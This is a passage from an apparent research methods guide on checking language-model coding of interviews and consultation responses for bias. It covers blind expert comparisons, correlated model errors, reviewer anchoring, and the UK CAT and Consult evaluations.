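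The test needs a large sample. Suppose the swap changes the code in 10% of passages, always in the same direction. The analyst needs at least six such changes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 30 passages, the test would miss the problem about 93% of the time. With 100, it would miss it about 6% of the time. The forty interviews should supply 100 usable passages, though several from one patient give less information than the same number from different people. The analyst can check the calculation by altering a known number of codes by hand and seeing whether the test detects them. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their rankings and recovered large planted differences well, but could not reliably tell the smallest ones from zero.

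If a code fails the dialect test, the analyst can rewrite its definition to depend on what people describe and not on how they say it, then repeat the test. If the gap remains, a person should apply that code. Translating everyone into standard English before coding would remove the cue, but it would also remove the participants' own words, which are often the reason for doing interviews.

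## Comparing the model with human coders without assuming the humans are right

When a model fails a test on a code, having a person apply that code instead helps only if the person applies it better. Most studies assume the person does when they score a model against a human reference coding. This assumption is a sensible starting point, because if two people work separately and keep choosing the same code, the code probably reflects something in the text.

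But coders can agree for bad reasons. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, argue that high agreement can hide shallow judgements, and that disagreement sometimes means a passage supports two readings. They describe a project in which agreement between experts rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after the experts discussed the cases they had labelled differently. The discussion may well have corrected mistakes, but agreement would have risen just as much if one expert had simply deferred to the more confident one.

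### How a high score can mislead

Suppose the code *holds back from doctor* truly applies to 20 of 100 survey answers. Two coders who trained together apply it only when a patient says so outright, and both code the same 10 answers. Model A codes those 10, finds eight of the other 10 that qualify, and wrongly adds two that don't. Model B codes the same 10 answers as the coders. The Jaccard score, which measures the overlap between two sets of coded answers, is 0.50 between Model A and the coders and 1.00 between Model B and the coders. Against the 20 answers the code truly applies to, Model A scores 0.82 and Model B scores 0.50.

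| Coder | Agreement with the human coders | Agreement with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each human coder | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Model B | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A team that picked the model closest to its coders would choose Model B, which misses half the patients. Model B gets a perfect score because it makes the same error as the coders, while Model A scores lower because it doesn't match their shared bias. A real project would not have the information in the right-hand column.

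More sophisticated statistical tests still use human coders as the standard. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares a model with each human annotator in turn. It supports replacing people if the model does as well as at least half of them, after an allowance for its lower cost. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces one of three human labels on each item with the model's label and checks whether agreement falls. It allows disagreement to grow by a tenth, so if people agree at 0.60, agreement in the mixed group has to stay reliably above 0.56.

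This test worked well on a set of images with known answers. It passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. Agreement is therefore a decent guide to accuracy where people are usually right, as they were for 94% of those images. But Omar and colleagues acknowledge that no such test can detect errors a model shares with the annotators. The test also favours the majority. In their simulations, a model that followed the smaller of two groups of annotators rarely passed when the larger group dominated.

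### A blind comparison

In July 2026, researchers from the University of Washington and the company Colleague AI published *Agreement Is Not Quality*. In their study, an expert judged codes assigned by people and by models without knowing which were which. The codes described 2,560 messages from 500 conversations that schoolteachers and other educators had with an AI platform. The codebook had 72 codes, such as *Grading* and *Unit Planning*. A message could receive any number of them and received about two on average.

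Three people with training in education did the human coding after three rounds of practice, in which they discussed borderline cases. They also wrote the definitions that the models received. Five models coded the messages one at a time using the same prompt.

The average Jaccard score was 0.30 between models and people and 0.52 between people. A person and a model who each assign two codes and share one score 0.33, so the average match was slightly worse. In an ordinary evaluation, researchers would have stopped there and concluded that the models were worse coders.

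The researchers then built 855 pairs of code sets, each pair for the same message. Of these, 555 compared a person with a model, and most of the rest compared two models or two people. The verifier, an education researcher with teaching experience who had taken no part in the coding, could choose either set, or call both or neither adequate. When comparing a person with a model, the verifier chose one set over the other in 515 pairs, and chose the person's codes in 265 of those (51.5%, 95% confidence interval 47% to 56%).

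| Model | Agreement with people | Share of decisive comparisons won against people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% |

The near-tie therefore depends on which models took part. The top three together won 171 of 310 comparisons (55%), which is weak evidence of an advantage, and the other two clearly lost. Agreement was still of some use, because the three models that matched people best also did best with the verifier. A team choosing between these models by agreement alone would have avoided the two worst.

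Agreement was more misleading as a way to compare models with people. The human coders had discussed borderline cases and settled them together, which raises their agreement whether or not they settled them well. The models had no part in those discussions. The two averages also come from different samples, since only 284 messages had codes from more than one person, while the comparison between people and models used 2,210.

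The researchers also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins and losses into a score for each coder. The probability that coder A beats coder B is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the two scores. Opus scored 0.351 and the best human coder 0.288, so Opus would win about 52% of comparisons between them. GPT-4o scored −0.524 and would lose to Opus about 71% of the time. A team would have gained much more by choosing Opus, the best model, over GPT-4o than by choosing it over the best human coder.

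### Four patterns among the codes

The results differed greatly between codes, despite the overall tie. For each code, the researchers looked at comparisons in which only one of the two sets contained it, and counted how often the verifier preferred that set. They found four patterns.

| Pattern | Example | Agreement | Preferred when a person applied the code | Preferred when a model applied it |
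|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and models agree and do equally well | *Special Education (IEP)* | 0.53, people with models | 64% | 64% |
| People agree with each other, but the verifier sides with the models | *ELA Skills Development* | 0.48, people with people | 30% | 61% |
| People and models disagree, and the verifier sides with the models | *Inquiry and Deep Questions* | 0.15, people with models | 23% | 65% |
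| People and models disagree, and the verifier sides with the people | *Tiered Scaffolding* | Low, people with models | 86% | 27% |

Messages about an IEP, an American pupil's special-education plan, usually name it. Tiered scaffolding means giving pupils different levels of support, and a coder often has to infer it. A request for three versions of a worksheet might be for pupils at three levels, or it might be to stop them copying from each other. The models applied the tiered scaffolding code too freely.

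The code for English language arts (ELA) is the study's best evidence that human coders can share a bias. The researchers think their coders were too cautious and left the code out where it belonged, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the coders had only been cautious, the verifier should have accepted the code where they did apply it. Instead, when only a person had applied it, the verifier chose the set of codes without it 70% of the time. The coders seem to have defined the code differently, not just more narrowly.

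The method makes it hard to be sure about individual codes, because the verifier chose between whole sets of codes. A set could win because of one code, and the others in it would be credited too. Rare codes also had few comparisons. The median was 18 per code, and if the verifier endorsed a code in 11 of 18 comparisons (61%), the 95% interval would run from 36% to 83%. With 72 codes, some striking differences will appear by chance.

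The study also reports codes on which people and models agreed moderately but the verifier endorsed neither, which suggests a shared error. Comparing pairs is a weak way to find such errors, because choosing between two sets can't expose a wrong code that both contain. The verifier could object only by calling neither set adequate, which happened in 27 of the 855 comparisons.

### How much one expert can settle

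The Washington study's biggest limitation is that one person did all the judging. When Martinez Montes and colleagues had four experts make similar comparisons, one chose the model's codes 87% of the time and another 42%. A team relying on just one of those experts could have reported anything from a large win for the model to a modest win for the human coders. The Washington researchers accept that a different expert might have sided with their coders. Their results therefore show that agreement and an expert's judgement can diverge, but they don't show that the human coders were wrong.

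The researchers also had an interest in the outcome. They withhold the platform's name, but two of the seven give Colleague AI as their affiliation, and its team page lists all seven, two as co-founders. The company makes an AI platform for schools, which is probably the one they studied. Blind judging protects against some of the bias these ties could cause, and the models came from other companies. A replication by a team without them would still be more useful than another analysis of the same data.

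Messages to an AI assistant are also very different from interviews. A teacher who asks for a lesson plan usually states what they want, while the patient whose daughter was in the room was describing something she avoids saying. The study doesn't report whether the errors fell more heavily on some teachers than on others. But it may understate what the models can do, because the researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, which worsened two models' results in the humanitarian coding test.

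### When the right answer is known

Some tasks have a factual answer, so people and models can both be scored against it. In *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, Törnberg (2024) used 500 Twitter posts by American politicians, half from each party. The coders had to guess the author's party from one post.

| Coder | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.4% |
| Three experts, majority answer | 86.0% |
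| Ten crowd workers, most common answer | 85.4% |
| Three experts, average | 83.0% |
| Crowd workers, average | 80.4% |

The three experts had doctorates in political science or related fields. One post, written by a Republican, explained how Down Syndrome Awareness Month helps people see the part that people with the condition play in their communities. Two of the experts and eight of ten crowd workers guessed that the author was a Democrat, probably because they associate Democrats with minority rights. GPT-4 correctly classified the author as a Republican. Its explanation was that concern for people with Down syndrome can go with opposition to abortion, although this may not reflect how it reached the answer.

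The experts' majority was wrong on 70 posts and GPT-4 on 33, so GPT-4 was right on at least 37 posts where the majority was wrong. If the majority had been the reference, those correct answers would have counted as mistakes.

This is good evidence that even experts can share a mistaken assumption, but it is weaker evidence about coding interviews. The task draws on knowledge of what members of each party tend to write, which is closer to estimating a group's opinion than to working out what one patient meant. Some of the posts may also have been in GPT-4's training data, with their writers' names. GPT-4 was less accurate in the other ten countries tested, where Törnberg compared it with simpler programs but not with people.

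### When several models agree

Agreement between several models can help a team without an answer key decide which codes to check first. In the Washington study, the chance that a human coder had also assigned a code rose from 12% when one of the five models assigned it to 63% when all five did. But these percentages measure how well the models predict the human coders, who may be wrong.

Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.37 to 0.68, so even the two least similar models agreed with each other more than models typically agreed with people. Of the codes that people assigned, 32% were not assigned by any model. Some of those were probably human mistakes, given how the verifier treated *ELA Skills Development*. Others, such as many uses of *Tiered Scaffolding*, were probably correct, and a team that kept only the models' codes would lose them.

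Agreement among models is strong evidence that a code is correct only if the models make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of five models wrongly adds a code to 10% of answers. If their errors are independent, all five will wrongly add it to one answer in 100,000, but if they all make errors on the same answers, they will wrongly add it to one in ten.

Real models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Agreement between models may therefore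 become less informative as models improve. The shared errors may arise because much of the models' training text probably overlaps and companies tune models in similar ways, though the study didn't test either explanation.

Adding models can make the result worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was correct 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was correct 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but wrong answers often won the vote.

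*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. If the errors are of similar size, averaging n forecasts with correlation r leaves this share of the original squared error:

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

For the three models, that is (1 + 2 × 0.77) / 3 = 0.85. Adding two models to the first removes only 15% of the error, whereas using three people with a correlation of 0.2 would remove 53%. The exact figures come from legal questions and forecasts and won't hold for interview coding, but they are a good reason not to count five models as five independent coders.

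### Running a blind comparison

The health service could adapt the Washington design before a model codes its four thousand survey answers. Two people and the model would separately code the same 300 answers. The people have to finish before seeing the model's codes, to avoid anchoring. They should record their original disagreements, even if they later resolve them.

Someone who won't be judging then lists the cases in which only the people or only the model applied a code. The verifiers see the answer, the code and its definition, but not who applied it or the model's explanation, which could sway them. Asking about one code at a time, such as "Does *holds back from doctor* apply to this answer?", is safer than asking verifiers to compare sets of codes. It requires more judgements, but verifiers can't favour a code because of the others in its set.

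The list also needs a random sample of cases in which the model and all the human coders applied the code, and another of cases in which none of them did. Only these cases can reveal an error that the people and the model share. Repeating a few cases later shows how consistent each verifier is. The verifier shouldn't be another model, because Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own company.

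With about 50 disputed cases for a code, a team would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting a verifier who sides with one source 70% of the time. It would need about 200 to have the same chance of detecting a 60% preference. A small team can't review that many for every code, so it should start with the codes its findings depend on, and code more answers if those codes are rare. It can then use the results to decide how to divide the work.

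| When only the model applied the code | When only the people applied it | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | Usually right | Each misses cases that the other finds | Have both code, and check the differences |
| Usually right | Usually wrong | The people misunderstand the code or overlook it | Let the model code, and check a sample |
| Usually wrong | Usually right | The model misses what the code requires | Let people code |
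| Usually wrong | Usually wrong | The definition is unclear, or everyone applies it too freely | Rewrite the definition and repeat the test |

The Washington researchers divided 49 of their 72 codes in a similar way. They judged that models could take over six with little or no review and would improve on human coding for another 12, while 15 needed human coders. For the remaining 16, a model would code and people would review the cases in which it reported low confidence. This works only if a model reports lower confidence when it is more likely to be wrong. Claude Opus's codes matched the human ones 17% of the time in its lowest confidence band and 83% in its highest, but Gemini Flash's match rate hardly changed between confidence levels of 0.5 and 0.9. Other teams can use the same method but would need to make their own list, because this one depends on one codebook, one set of models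 and one verifier.

Before giving a code to the model, the team should also compare the verifiers' judgements for older and younger patients, or whichever groups the study concerns. The coders' mistakes carry over into the regression test from the Rohingya study, so the team could use the verifiers' answers there instead.

### Choosing the verifiers

A doctor would be a poor choice as the only verifier for *holds back from doctor*, because the code concerns what patients keep from doctors. Expertise can come from experience as well as training. *Best practice framework for Patient and Public Involvement (PPI)*, which reviews ways of analysing mental health research with patients, cites a study in which researchers who had used services coded the material for experiences and feelings, while university researchers coded it for processes and procedures. In the diabetes study, GPT-4o's coding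 also leaned towards structures and procedures, so an academic verifier might favour a model's coding because it resembles their own.

The choice of verifier can change the result when the data concern a marginalised group. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 200 social media comments aimed at disabled people and found that AI models rated the comments as less toxic than disabled people did. A sole verifier with no experience of such comments might well have agreed with the models.

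Omar and colleagues found a similar problem in safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Four models passed their test with all annotators pooled, but when they tested 13 demographic groups separately, only one model passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. The pooled result therefore can't replace the separate ones. A failure in one group still doesn't prove that a model misjudges that group's views, because models also fail the test when there is too little evidence.

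At least two verifiers should therefore come from the group whose words the team is coding, since one person can't speak for the whole group. They need pay, time and training in the codebook. The team also needs to choose carefully which material they see, because in a small community a verifier may recognise the speaker even after the team has removed the names. *Involving an individual with lived‐experience in a co‐analysis of qualitative data* (Hemming, Pratt and colleagues, 2021) describes the benefits and difficulties of having someone who had lived in prison help analyse interviews.

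If that is too much to ask, *Involving service users in the qualitative analysis of patient narratives* suggests a lighter arrangement. Before the analysis starts, the researchers ask people with relevant experience for their reflections and use these to guide what they look for. Later they show them the themes and ask whether anything is missing. This won't measure a model's errors code by code, but a patient whose daughter set up the call for them could tell the health service to look for what patients leave unsaid. The team can still add a verifier trained in research methods. If the verifier and the patients disagree about a code, the report should give both results, because an average would hide whose reading the team had followed.

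## Testing for unequal treatment in live use: two UK government tools

Most of the bias tests so far come from research studies, but two UK government teams have also tested tools that officials use on real public consultations. The Department for Transport built its Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute and has used it on about 200,000 responses. The government's Incubator for AI built Consult, and the sign-up page for *Consult* (2026) announces a rollout across government in 2027. Neither team found evidence of bias, but how reassuring that is depends on who was in the tests and what the human checkers could see.

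### From responses to themes

In both tools, a model proposes themes, officials revise the list, and a model then marks which themes each response mentions.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes how CAT identifies themes in responses and codes each response against them. Google's Gemini models read the responses in batches several times, in a new random order each time. CAT merges overlapping themes and also searches for what the team calls "golden insights", rare themes that matter for policy. This search is a sensible precaution because merging batches can easily lose minority views. Officials then read a random sample of responses and add, delete, split or reword themes. Finally, the models code every response several times, and a theme counts only if a majority of runs assign it.

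Consult works in much the same way. It first sorts responses by whether they support the proposal, then generates themes from batches of similar responses, condenses the list and rewrites the themes in neutral language. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a transparency record for the tool in May 2025, when it ran on GPT-4o.

The officials' review can matter for fairness. In a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, one of Consult's themes covered all protected characteristics together, and the officials split it into a theme for each (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025, *Consult Evaluation*). Without the split, the results would not have shown whether people were worried about age, disability or another characteristic.

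But officials can only add themes they come across. The transport team made a calculator for how many responses to read, which gives a starting sample of 120 if there are 15 themes and each appears in at least 5% of responses. A theme that 1% of people raise would be absent from such a sample about 30% of the time, and one that 25 people in 25,000 raise would be absent 89% of the time. The review is therefore a good check on common themes, but officials mostly have to trust the tool to find rare ones.

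### CAT's blind and live scores

The Department for Transport tested CAT in two ways. In the blind tests, people and CAT analysed the same responses independently. In the live pilots, officials amended CAT's output where they disagreed with it, and the evaluators then compared the original with the amended version.

| | Blind tests | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Human themes that CAT found | 75% (124 of 165) | 90% (of 480) |
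| F1 score for theme mapping | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Precision of mapping | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall of mapping | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Responses in the mapping check | 9,098 | 720 |

The gap between 0.75 and 0.93 does not measure the effect of showing people CAT's answers, because the two sets of tests also used different questions, themes and coders. Crowd workers did much of the blind coding, and the team upgraded the models during the pilots. For theme generation, a model decided which themes matched in the blind tests, while people did so in the live ones.

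Reviewers in the live pilots may have accepted themes that they wouldn't have assigned themselves. They removed only about 4% of the themes CAT assigned, whereas in the blind tests about 29% of CAT's themes were ones the human coders had not assigned. But the live themes may also have been clearer.

For two questions, CAT can be compared with pairs of professional researchers, using 50 responses each. On the blind question, the researchers' kappa with each other was 0.77, while CAT's with a researcher was 0.60. On the other question, from a survey of residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine, the researchers' kappa was 0.75, and CAT's was 0.92 after a researcher had reviewed its output. These results fit the suspicion, but there is too little data to confirm it.

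The live figure for rare themes ("golden insights") needs particular care because officials made their final lists by revising CAT's output. CAT found 90% of the 749 golden insights on those lists, and 100% in the largest consultation, on driving test bookings. The 100% means that the officials added no rare themes, which is unsurprising if they read only a small sample of the roughly 25,000 responses to each question. The blind tests didn't score rare themes separately.

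### How Consult could agree with reviewers more than they agreed with each other

The largest evaluation of either tool is the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) of Pathways to Work, a consultation by the Department for Work and Pensions on reforming disability benefits and employment support. The consultation had 17 open questions, and 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Two people separately checked each of 17,000 responses, and one person checked each of the other 70,738. In both phases, the reviewers saw the themes Consult had assigned already ticked.

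| | Consult and one reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 score | 0.816 | 0.710 |
| Identical themes | 73% | 65% |

The Incubator for AI concludes from this that Consult maps themes at least as well as people do. However, the comparison favours Consult because both reviewers began with its answer. Suppose each reviewer changes a random 27% of responses. Each then agrees with Consult on 73%, but both leave only 0.73 × 0.73 = 53% unchanged. The two reviewers would so agree with each other less than either agrees with Consult, however good or bad Consult's coding was. The reviewers actually agreed with each other on 65% of responses, which is higher than 53% probably because some responses were easy and because reviewers sometimes made the same correction.

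A fair baseline requires people to code from scratch. DSIT reports an earlier test in which they did, with 200 responses to each of three questions. Two policy advisers matched a senior adviser's themes 70% to 73% of the time. GPT-4o did worse, at 62%, but the two advisers also matched each other only 62% of the time, so its level of disagreement was not unusual.

The Pathways reviewers did more than approve Consult's theme assignments. In the single-review phase, they added 19,047 assignments and removed 6,498, so by their standards Consult missed themes more often than it wrongly added them. They spent a median of 19 seconds per response, and more time on long responses.

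Consult's F1 scores differed widely between two review phases on a separate set of responses, submitted through a campaign website. When two people reviewed each response, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against them, and they scored 0.48 against each other. In the single-review phase, Consult scored 0.86. The Incubator describes this as a marked improvement in performance, but a change in the themes, the responses or the reviewers' willingness to edit could also explain it. Averaging the two phases would be meaningless until the cause is known.

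### Experiments on anchoring

To measure anchoring, researchers have to give the same material to people who see the model's answer and people who don't. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, did this with 410 crowd workers. Their main material was 200 quotations from community conversations in New York about COVID-19, and the codebook had 20 themes. Five people coded each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

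GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 when measured against people working alone and 0.79 when measured against people who had seen its suggestions. The quotations and GPT-4's answers were identical in both comparisons, so the rise came from the human coding. A Llama model's score rose by about the same amount. The suggestions also changed the findings. People applied the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data to 4 quotations when they worked alone and to 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. They didn't work faster with suggestions, but most groups felt more confident in their answers.

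Expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, had four policy experts code interviews about AI policy in India. Their agreement with GPT-4 averaged a kappa of 0.44 when they worked unaided and 0.72 when they saw its suggestions. They also worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions.

The same study tested how themes are developed. Two experts saw GPT-4's list of 22 topics, and two worked without it. The pair with the list produced 12 topics, and the pair without it produced 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, five of which were missing from GPT-4's list. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping although it covered little of the text. With only two people in each group, personal style could account for much of the difference between the pairs. But if the effect is real, officials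 who start from a tool's list may be less likely to notice what it left out.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. They corrected fewer errors when doing so took extra effort, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which probably describes the same experiment, reports that sceptical annotators overlooked fewer of the system's errors. Disagreeing also takes extra effort in Consult, where a reviewer can accept the suggested themes just by saving them but has to work through a list of tick boxes to disagree.

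Annotators are sometimes right to agree with a model's suggestion. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what speakers' words reveal about them, a model caught examples that human annotators had overlooked. The annotators recorded their own labels before seeing the model's, which keeps this benefit and preserves an independent human judgement. *Poli-Bias* (2026) had already collected labels from people who saw an earlier model's ratings, so it treated agreement with those labels as inflated and relied on a separate blind study for its evaluation.

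### CAT's demographic regression

The transport team tested CAT for bias on blind data, which avoids anchoring. It used answers from 1,204 people, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, to three questions (3,612 answers in all). The human coders saw neither CAT's output nor the respondents' demographic details. Both used the same human-made list of themes. The team calculated an F1 score for each answer and fitted this regression:

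y = α + Xβ + δ + ε

Here y is the F1 score for one answer, X records the person's age group, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and main language, and β contains the difference in score associated with each characteristic. The term δ accounts for differences in question difficulty, α is the intercept, and ε is the unexplained variation. The intervals below are approximate because the published standard errors used to calculate them are rounded to two decimal places.

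| Group (people) | Compared with | Difference in F1 | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled (226) | Not disabled | +0.01 | −0.01 to +0.03 |
| English not main language (129) | English main language | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.03 |
| Aged 60 or over (57) | Under 30 | +0.02 | −0.02 to +0.06 |
| Black or Black British (270) | White | +0.02 | 0.00 to +0.04 |
| Asian or Asian British (307) | White | +0.03 | +0.01 to +0.05 |
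| Mixed or multiple ethnic groups (202) | White | +0.03 | +0.01 to +0.05 |
| Men (576) | Women | −0.01 | −0.03 to +0.01 |

The model explained about 0.1% of the variation in scores. The two statistically significant differences, for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents, were small and in those groups' favour, and they mostly disappeared when the team analysed each question separately. This is good evidence that CAT's overall accuracy doesn't vary much between these groups when they write this kind of answer. The evidence is weaker for people whose main language isn't English, because the data don't rule out a disadvantage of about five points.

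The main limitation is the sample. People who take paid online surveys usually write English comfortably, and the Department for Transport acknowledges that they may not represent others with the same recorded characteristics. Only seven respondents had no formal qualifications, seven were in minority gender categories and 11 were 70 or over, so the team couldn't analyse those groups separately. Judging by the published effect sizes, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.25. With seven people answering three questions each, the estimate would be uncertain by about 0.11 either way, so only a very large gap would be detectable.

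The team also lists leaving demographic details out of CAT's prompts as a safeguard, but the dialect-swap experiments showed that a model can still react to how people write. The team regards language as the main way bias could enter.

### Consult's disability analysis

Consult's test, by contrast, used real responses to a consultation on disability benefits. It compared people by whether they said they had a health condition or disability, which is the obvious characteristic to check first. Its weakness is that its reviewers had seen Consult's answers.

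| Health condition or disability? | Responses that reviewers changed | Average F1 score (95% interval) | "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 27.0% | 0.819 (0.815 to 0.822) | 4.41% |
| No | 27.6% | 0.815 (0.806 to 0.822) | 4.39% |
| Prefer not to say | 25.8% | 0.808 (0.796 to 0.819) | 5.80% |

The scores for disabled and non-disabled people are almost identical, and the sample is large enough to rule out a substantial difference in how often reviewers disagreed with Consult. This also rules out a substantial difference in how often Consult was wrong, but only if reviewers noticed errors equally well for both groups.

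Suppose a tool makes mistakes on 20% of responses from one group and 10% from another. If reviewers catch 40% of the mistakes in the first group and 80% in the second, they will correct 8% of responses in each, so the test will show no difference. This could happen if one group's answers are longer or less direct, so that a wrong theme still looks plausible at a glance. The Pathways data don't show that it did happen. A blind sample from the same consultation would have shown whether it did.

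### "None of the above" as a test for missing themes

A mapping score can be high even when a theme is missing from the list. The Pathways evaluation addressed this by letting reviewers, but not Consult, mark a response "None of the above" when it made a substantive point that the list didn't cover. If the list had suited non-disabled people better, that label should have been more common among disabled people's responses.

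Reviewers ticked the box for 4.5% of responses overall, and at practically the same rate for disabled and non-disabled people. Comparing these rates is a clever, easy way to check theme generation, which the CAT regression didn't cover. Consult couldn't tick the box in advance, so each tick came from a reviewer's own judgement.

The test can reveal gaps in a list of themes. In the Scottish consultation, Makinson and colleagues found that reviewers added a similar label, "Other", to 14% of responses. Some reviewers had found a missing theme, some wanted a place for generally negative responses, and some had overlooked a theme that was on the list. The reviewers later thought that most of these responses fitted themes on Consult's original long list. Many of the gaps therefore came from shortening and editing that list, and the reviewers wished they had changed the original themes less.

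The higher rate among people who preferred not to state their disability status deserves more attention than it received. Their responses fell outside the list about a third more often. The Incubator for AI dismissed this difference because Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was only 0.02, well below the usual threshold of 0.1 for a small effect. But V is bound to be low when both the label and the group are uncommon. Some of these people may have been disabled and wary of telling a department that was considering changes to their benefits. That is speculation, but an official could check it by reading their responses.

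Disabled people also wrote roughly three-quarters of the responses with a recorded disability status, judging by the widths of the published intervals, so they had a strong influence on the themes. A similar result would be more informative in a consultation on parking charges, for example, where disabled people might write 5% of the responses and their concerns could easily be left out.

The label will also miss some gaps, as any check of whole responses does. A reviewer who sees a response with one familiar point and one new one may tick the familiar theme without recording the new point.

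### What the findings of no bias leave out

Neither team could test a characteristic it hadn't recorded. The Pathways analysis treats disability as a yes-or-no answer, so it can't show whether Consult was less accurate for people with learning disabilities than for people with back pain. It also doesn't compare people by ethnicity, age or first language. The transport team did ask about types of disability, but had too few people with each type to analyse.

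Both teams also averaged accuracy across themes, which can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose *can't travel alone* applies to 30 of 100 disabled people and 30 of 100 others. A tool misses it for ten disabled people and wrongly adds it for ten others, giving totals of 20 and 40. Suppose also that each miss leaves a response with one correct theme instead of two, and each addition gives a response two themes instead of one. Every affected response then has an F1 score of 0.67. The two groups can therefore have the same average score, even though the tool's totals differ by 20 people and the true totals are equal. The code-by-code regression from the Rohingya study would have detected this.

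Rare themes are another gap. To check whether corrections would change the main findings, the Incubator ranked each question's themes by frequency before and after review. The average theme moved by half a place, and only 4 of 140 moved by more than two. But the ranking excluded themes mentioned in fewer than 5% of responses, so on a question with 5,000 responses it would leave out a theme that 240 people raised. The exclusion is reasonable for judging the main message, since small changes in count can move a rare theme many places. However, rare themes are also where wrongly added cases can most easily outnumber real ones.

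Even a one-place change in the ranking of themes can matter. On one question in the Scottish consultation, Consult assigned the most common theme to 318 responses and the next to 277. After review, the counts were 250 and 329, so the two themes swapped places and the officials had a different leading theme, by 79 responses.

### Designing a stronger test

Each team should copy something the other did. The transport team's blind coding would have made the Pathways result much more convincing, and the transport team's regression would be more useful with real consultation responses. Neither change would require officials to code everything by hand. People could code a random sample before seeing the tool's answers, as in *WhoSaidIt*. Any changes they made after seeing those answers would measure anchoring and might also reveal what they had missed.

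The random sample should include extra responses from small groups. If scores vary as much as they did for CAT, officials would need about 400 responses from each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.05 gap in F1. For the themes that matter most to the decision, they should count missed and wrongly added cases separately for each group. Somebody should read every "None of the above" response from a small group to see whether they all make the same point, since the rate alone can't show this.

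Members of the public seem to want checks like these. In Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?*, a study of 144 people who discussed Consult in small groups, 85% chose human oversight as a necessary safeguard. Some doubted the tool would understand slang or emotional language, and participants suggested more checking for sensitive and local issues.

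Officials also need to repeat the tests when the model changes. The transport team had to rewrite and re-evaluate its prompts after upgrades. The Incubator's *Insights* page, archived in mid-2026, lists no evaluation of Consult later than September 2025, so the published evidence could be more than a year old by the time every department can use the tool.

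## How coding errors change a study's conclusions, and how to correct them

A team that finds more errors in the model's codes for one group than for another can still use those codes if people hand-code a random sample of the same answers. From that sample, the team can estimate how far the errors have shifted each group's total and then correct the totals.

### A false gap of 10.5 points

Suppose 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients answer the survey, and 30% of each group mention needing a relative to connect. The model finds 90% of these mentions in both groups. Among patients who don't mention this need, it wrongly adds the code to 5% of the younger ones and 20% of the older ones, perhaps because older patients more often mention their children in passing.

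| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| True mentions | 300 | 300 |
| True mentions the model finds | 270 | 270 |
| Codes the model wrongly adds | 35 | 140 |
| Total the model reports | 305 (30.5%) | 410 (41%) |
| Correct decisions | 93.5% | 83% |

The model is right on 88% of all decisions and has an F1 score of 0.82, which many teams would accept. Yet its coding makes older patients seem a third more likely to need a relative's help, when there is no real difference. An ordinary significance test puts the probability that chance alone would produce such a gap at about one in a million, because it accounts for luck in who answered the survey but not for coding errors. With 10,000 patients in each group, the false gap would still be 10.5 points and would look even more certain.

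A more accurate coder can bias a study's estimate more than a less accurate one. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 hospital records from a study of whether a new drug causes more adverse reactions. The true effect was a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0. A coder with 85% accuracy and random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Two more accurate coders, whose errors were mostly missed reactions in one group of patients, produced estimates further from 1.0. The estimate was 0.37 when the missed reactions were mostly among patients on the new drug (93.6% accuracy) and 1.43 when they were mostly in the comparison group (93.8% accuracy).

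Yang and Wang also rescored pupils' essays from a real trial of a literacy programme. The effect was 0.44 when calculated from trained human raters' scores. It was also positive with each of eight language models' scores, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, so a team could nearly double its reported effect by switching models. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not produce the estimate closest to 0.44. These differences don't prove that the models were wrong, because the human scores may also be biased.

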